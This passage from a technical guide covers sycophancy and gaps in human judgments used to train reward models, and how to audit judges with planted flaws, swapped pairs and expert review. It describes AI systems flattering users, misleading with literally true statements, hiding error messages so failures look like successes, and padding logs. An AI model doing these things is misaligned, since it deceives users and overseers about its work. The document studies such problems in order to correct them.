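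*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found the same kind of problem. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but all four kinds of misleading language the study measured also became more common on its shopping benchmark. One of them was paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts in which the user states a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With more answers to choose from, agreement became more common on the prompts where it scored higher, and less common on the rest. This result supports their account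 of how training spreads a trait, but doesn't show how much of the preference for agreement came from human labels.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses what happens when a judge sees only part of what an AI system did. In its examples, the system carries out tasks on a computer and the judge sees only a log. Training can reward the system for hiding error messages, so that failures look like successes. If the judge is suspicious of short logs, training can also reward the system for producing long, unnecessary ones to prove it did the work. Systems that write research reports could learn similar habits, such as leaving out a failed search or adding unnecessary citations.

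### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

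The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and a user who is wrong may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

OpenAI's pre-release checks had much the same weakness. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. A developer who both trains and tests a model on people's approval is unlikely to find the flaws those people miss.

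The case is weaker evidence about paid judges who compare long outputs, because users were rating single answers in their own conversations and OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used new data and its memory of past chats. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. It later added that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when user tests look good.

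### Modelling fixes and the data they need

Labels alone can't show whether evaluators didn't value an attribute or didn't notice it, so separating the two requires extra information or an assumption. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes three general options for developers. They can collect other kinds of feedback, make stronger assumptions, or look for a solution that does acceptably well under every reward that fits the data. The last option needs no new data, but it may be too cautious to be useful if the possible rewards include both a strong preference for A and a strong preference for B.

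If the developer knows which trait is getting too much reward, the simplest fix is to penalise it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops agreement with false beliefs from rising above its original level. In the padding example, this penalty would equal the score gap of 0.20. Applying a penalty requires a detector for the trait during training, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Padding is fairly easy to detect, but inaccuracy is much harder, and a developer who could detect it reliably could have rewarded accuracy directly.

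Another approach is to make the reward model ignore features that shouldn't matter. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average scores hardly changed with the length of answers to maths problems. Ignoring length could stop a model from padding its reports, but it wouldn't make the reward model favour the accurate one of two equally long reports.

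*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also tries to teach the reward model which attributes should matter. A language model rewrites an answer to change one important attribute, such as its accuracy, and the developer labels the better version. The method also pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie, so the reward model learns not to reward bullet points when the content is irrelevant. For long reports, this looks more promising than collecting more ordinary labels, because whoever inserts a false figure knows which version is worse. The method requires a list of the attributes that matter and careful checks on the rewriting. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones models make on their own.

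Some developers want reward models to estimate both a score and its uncertainty. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons can't determine both, because doubling every score and every uncertainty leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Labelling whether each output passes two fixed levels of quality, such as "usable" and "excellent", solves this. But a judge who misses a false figure when comparing reports will probably miss it when rating one of them, so these labels set the scale without adding the attribute that the judgments miss.

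A developer can also change what judges know, then check how their choices change. *From Observation to Intervention* argues for deliberate changes like this over more passive observation. For long reports, the developer could compare ordinary and informed judges, as described earlier. Pairs with the same content but different formatting would show the default, because the content can't explain any preference between them. Judges' response times can also help.

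Suppose formatting has no effect, and 55% of ordinary judges and 88% of informed judges choose A. The log-odds are 0.2 and 2.0, so ordinary judges have about a tenth of the informed judges' attention on this kind of pair. A developer could then multiply the score gaps on similar pairs by 10, but this would also multiply the noise. With 400 ordinary labels, the margin of error around 0.2 is about 0.2, so after the correction the true difference could be anywhere from 0 to 4. For pairs like these, the developer would probably do better to pay for informed judges than to correct the ordinary labels.

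## Testing whether the judgments can be trusted

Labels alone don't show which attributes judges missed, so a team has to test its judges on pairs where it already knows something about the answer. The table lists five tests in the order to run them. Planted flaws come first because the other results matter less if judges can't find flaws the team planted.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
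| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs with a planted flaw | How often judges reject an output with a known flaw | Kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant |
| Repeated pairs with the sides swapped | Guessing, unstable views and a habit of picking one side | Mistakes that a judge makes every time |
| Pairs that differ only in length or layout | The influence of surface features | Whether informed judges would be influenced too |
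| Slow expert review of a sample | Shared mistakes on real outputs | Anything the experts also overlook |
| A check for cycles | Choices that no single set of scores can explain | An attribute that everyone always ignores |

### Pairs with a planted flaw

Someone copies a sound report and damages the copy in one way, such as changing a revenue figure, deleting an essential point or breaking a step in the argument. A specialist confirms that the damaged version is worse. A writer should also reword one of the two versions throughout, because the changed line would stand out if they were otherwise identical. The team then mixes these pairs with ordinary ones, without telling the judges.

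People often miss planted errors even when looking for errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors, depending on the paper. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians who checked AI-drafted replies to patients missed about two thirds of the drafts that contained errors.

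Suppose judges compare 200 pairs of reports, each pair with a flaw planted in one report, and choose the sound report in 116. Their accuracy is 116/200, or 58%. The standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 51% to 65%.

The team can conclude that these judges do slightly better than guessing on flaws of this kind. If it decided beforehand that it needed 70% accuracy, it can also conclude that the judges fall short. The result is consistent with only 16% of judges noticing the flaws and the other 84% guessing. Half of the guesses would be right, so the expected accuracy would be 16 + 42 = 58%.

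The team can't conclude that a larger panel would fix the problem. If judges have a 58% chance on every pair, a majority of 25 independent judges will be right about 79% of the time. But the average could also hide a mixture like this one:

| Planted flaw | Chose the sound report |
| --- | --- |
| False figure in the summary | 40 of 50 |
| Missing point | 27 of 50 |
| Broken step in the reasoning | 27 of 50 |
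| Contradiction between distant pages | 22 of 50 |

More judges would improve the labels for false figures but might make them worse for contradictions. With 50 pairs, 22 correct choices could also come from guessing, so a team that cares about contradictions should plant about 200 of them.

The interval also assumes independent judgments. If 20 judges each saw 10 pairs, with the correlation of 0.05 used earlier, the interval would widen just enough to include 50%.

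Planted flaws may be easier to notice than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests AI reviewers on contradictions that a model inserted into papers. When people checked 50 of these insertions, they rated 34% as fitting poorly with the surrounding sentences, though only 8% as obviously written by AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes AI-written research towards looking correct to human judges. The errors that survive such training may be the ones people tend to miss. Accuracy on planted flaws therefore probably overestimates accuracy on real ones.

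Omissions need their own set of pairs. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions.

### Repeated pairs with the sides swapped

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of items as a cheap check. The repeats should come days later, with the left and right outputs swapped. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases overall. A judge who gives their usual answer 80% of the time would match themselves at that rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

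When a comparison is repeated with the sides swapped, a judge who changes their answer has picked the same side twice. Suppose judges change their answers in 32 of 100 repeats. If they picked left both times in 16 of those and right both times in the other 16, they are inconsistent but don't favour a side. If they picked left both times in 28 of the 32, position is influencing them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no such tendency when people compared short chat replies, but a judge of long reports may be tired by the time they reach the second one.

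A few pairs can contain the same output twice, as in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). A judge who rates one copy "much better" than the other probably hasn't read them.

Judges can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent. So will someone who never checks accuracy. Pooled results can look even more reliable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split its data into random halves and found that the halves gave nearly the same results, with a reliability above 0.96 out of 1. The paper notes that this score isn't a ceiling on human performance. The score shows that another sample of similar judgments would probably give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

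### Pairs that differ only in length or layout

If layout isn't part of the intended standard, judges should choose plain and polished versions of the same report equally often. Testing the effect of length requires the padded and usefully extended versions described earlier, along with informed judges to separate bias from taste. The effect can be large, since lawyers went from mostly choosing the better documents to mostly rejecting them when researchers reversed which was longer. Tone and the number of citations are also worth varying, because the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and citation volume.

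These results are more useful when combined with those from the planted flaws. Suppose 60% of judges choose the polished version of an otherwise identical report. That is a log-odds of 0.41 in favour of polish, while the 58% accuracy on planted flaws is a log-odds of 0.32 in favour of the sound report. If the two effects add, judges will choose a plain, sound report over a polished, flawed one only about 48% of the time. The team should include some pairs of this kind to check whether the effects do add.

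### Slow expert review and a check for cycles

Planted flaws cover only the problems the team thought of, so experts should also review a random sample of real pairs. Two experts work separately, without seeing the labels, and check sources and calculations for as long as they need. If each expert spends three hours on each pair, 50 pairs take 300 hours, which is enough time for 1,200 ordinary judgments of 15 minutes each.

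Suppose the experts agree that the majority label was wrong on 15 of the 50 pairs. The estimated error rate is then 30%, with an interval from about 17% to 43%. That interval is too wide to compare two panels but narrow enough to show a serious problem. The experts' notes on what the judges missed may be more useful than the percentage, because they suggest what to plant next.

Experts miss things too, and they agree with each other on only about 71% of research reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, experts agreed more on law and regulation (0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than on the arts (0.35). Expert review is therefore a better reference for questions that evidence can settle.

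Capture-recapture, a method for counting wild animals, can also estimate how many flaws two experts missed. If one expert finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 16, so they missed about four. The true total will be higher if some flaws are hard for everyone to see.

For the cycle check, each judge compares all three pairs among three outputs for the same request. A cycle occurs when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge who guesses will produce a cycle 25% of the time, and one who gives the right answer on each pair 80% of the time will produce a cycle 16% of the time. If judges produce many more cycles than expected from their consistency on repeated pairs, they may be using different attributes for different pairs. This is the weakest of the five tests because, as with the Chatbot Arena votes,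 an excess of cycles can have several causes.

### What judges' explanations are worth

Many teams ask judges to explain their choices, and a sensible explanation seems to show that the judge chose carefully. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with choice blindness, a method in which an experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one they rejected. In the original choice blindness experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and failed to notice 87% of the swaps.

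Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After ten of these choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. On four of those ten pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected. People pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four.

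Wu then classified the explanations by which response they described:

| Explanation | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the rejected response now on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match with either | 71 | 35.5% |

One person had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

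Someone who fails to notice a swap can still have a preference. About a third of the explanations described the response the person had originally chosen, which suggests that many people remembered a real reason and trusted the screen. Nine people pointed out none of their swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so they may have noticed and kept quiet. People made their choices before any swap took place, so the study doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong or estimate how many are.

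The responses were at most 500 characters long, and the page that asked for a reason didn't show the two responses side by side. People might notice a swap more easily with reports, which are more distinctive than short replies, but they would also have far more to remember. Language models first classified the explanations, which Wu says were then checked by hand.

The experiment shows that people can write a plausible defence of an output they rejected. A team that wants to use raters' explanations as evidence should ask for something it can check, such as the page and sentence that decided their choice.

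Model judges have a related weakness. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected, and nine almost always objected. But when the experimenter openly favoured the other response, the typical model gave way 91% of the time. These were older models, so the rates may have changed, but it is still sensible to keep the team's opinion out of a model judge's instructions.

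### Why a reward model's accuracy can hide bad labels

Teams often check a reward model by seeing how often it gives the higher score to the preferred output in pairs held back from training. Wu tested how well this check detects bad labels by randomly flipping labels in a public dataset of 160,800 training pairs. The test labels stayed as they were. These are the results for the smaller of two reward models:

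| Training labels flipped | Drop in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Wu also measured signal strength as the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses. This gap halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Accuracy barely changed because it depends only on which response scores higher, and the gaps can shrink a lot before the order changes. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since flipping a quarter of the labels turns a 60–40 split into 55–45, which halves the lead over an even split.

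The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps removed nearly all of the signal, while flipping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it. With half of all labels flipped at random, picking the highest-scoring of 64 responses was no better than picking one at random, although the reward model's score for the chosen response kept rising as the number of responses increased.

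Both reward models were small, and the data were short chats. Random flips are also an easier test than shared errors. If every judge ignores accuracy, the held-out labels won't reflect it either, and a reward model trained on those judgments can score well without tracking accuracy. A better check is to run the reward model on the planted-flaw pairs, where the right answer doesn't come from the judges.

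### What response times and gaze add

A label doesn't show whether the judge found the choice easy. Xing looked for that information in an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the right answer and the size of the difference.

On average, people took 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing calculated that one choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is little for a single trial but about 350 times as much as the choice carried.

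Gaze also predicted choices. When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, enough to turn an even split into 71–29. Looking may have influenced the choice, or people may have looked longer at a bar they were already about to choose.

Ideally, response times would separate pairs of long outputs that are hard to judge because they are close from pairs whose differences are hidden, but nobody has shown that they can do this for reports. Everything a person needs to judge two bars is visible at once, whereas the time spent on a report depends on its length and how much the judge skims. A judge could miss a false figure quickly by never looking for it, or slowly by looking and not finding it. Practice also affects response times. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), the average time people took to compare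 social media posts fell from 31.7 seconds on the first pair to 13.2 on the fifteenth.

Studies of reading give some support. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 people moved a mouse over blurred text to reveal it. Pairs of judges who disagreed read slightly more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 milliseconds per word, against 315) and went back and forth between the responses more often, but they read about the same share of the words. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded people's mouse movements and used webcams to track their gaze. Adding these data to a model that predicted people's choices raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%. Mouse movements helped more with long responses, because people had to scroll. But people tended to read further into the response they preferred, so these data may predict a choice without showing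 whether it was right.

The most practical use of planted flaws may be to find out why judges miss them. Suppose 60 of the 84 wrong choices in the worked example came from judges who never scrolled to the page with the flaw. Those judges need more time or a display that shows them the passage. The other 24 choices came from judges who had the page on their screens and may need help checking it.

### Deciding what to change

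Before changing anything, the team should check that informed judges reliably choose the sound reports in the same planted-flaw pairs. If they don't, the team has to settle its standard for judging reports before the rest of the audit can suggest a remedy.

| What the audit shows | What to do | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges beat guessing on every important kind of flaw, but often change their answers | Add judges | Each extra judgment costs as much as the first |
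| Judges do much better when they have longer | Add time | Doubling the time halves the number of judgments a budget covers |
| Judges find a flaw when asked about it, but overlook it in their overall choice | Split the task | Scoring a pair of legal documents by rubric took five times as long as choosing |
| Judges choose well once the relevant passages are in front of them | Change the display | Someone has to prepare the material, and judges may rely on it too much |
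| No remedy reaches the accuracy the team needs | Stop using comparisons for that attribute and use checkable tests | Someone has to build the tests, and they cover only what they measure |

Adding judges is the easiest change, but it gets expensive when accuracy is low. If each judge has a 58% chance of being right on every pair, a majority vote needs about 63 independent judges to be right 90% of the time. At 15 minutes each, that is nearly 16 hours of work per pair, or about $220 at the $14 an hour that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid its participants. Lawyers and other specialists would cost far more. Two experts could each review the same pair for three hours, which would take well under half as much total time.

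Giving judges more time is a better use of money than hiring more judges if it raises accuracy enough. The number of judges needed falls with the square of how far their accuracy exceeds guessing, so doubling the time is worthwhile if it raises accuracy from 58% to more than about 61%. A test with 200 pairs under each condition can't confirm a gain that small, because a difference of less than about 10 points could easily be chance. The team should therefore look for a larger improvement before paying for the extra time.

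Testing one remedy on 200 new pairs with planted flaws takes about 50 hours at 15 minutes a pair, which costs $700 at $14 an hour. The team should try the remedy that best fits the audit's findings, then repeat the length and layout test in case judges have found a new shortcut.

The team should set a stopping rule before seeing the results. One reasonable rule is to stop using comparisons for an attribute if, after the most promising remedies have been tried, the top of the 95% interval for judges' accuracy is still below the required level. If the requirement is 70%, judges who still got 116 of 200 right would fail, because the interval reaches only about 65%. The team would then check that attribute directly by running the code, recalculating the figures or looking up each citation.

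Passing those tests shouldn't be the whole reward, because a model trained on them alone may neglect everything they leave out. Judges can still compare the passing outputs on attributes they assess well, such as clarity. If judges can't assess an attribute and no test can check it, the team should not claim that the labels measure it, and should keep people responsible for it wherever the outputs are used.
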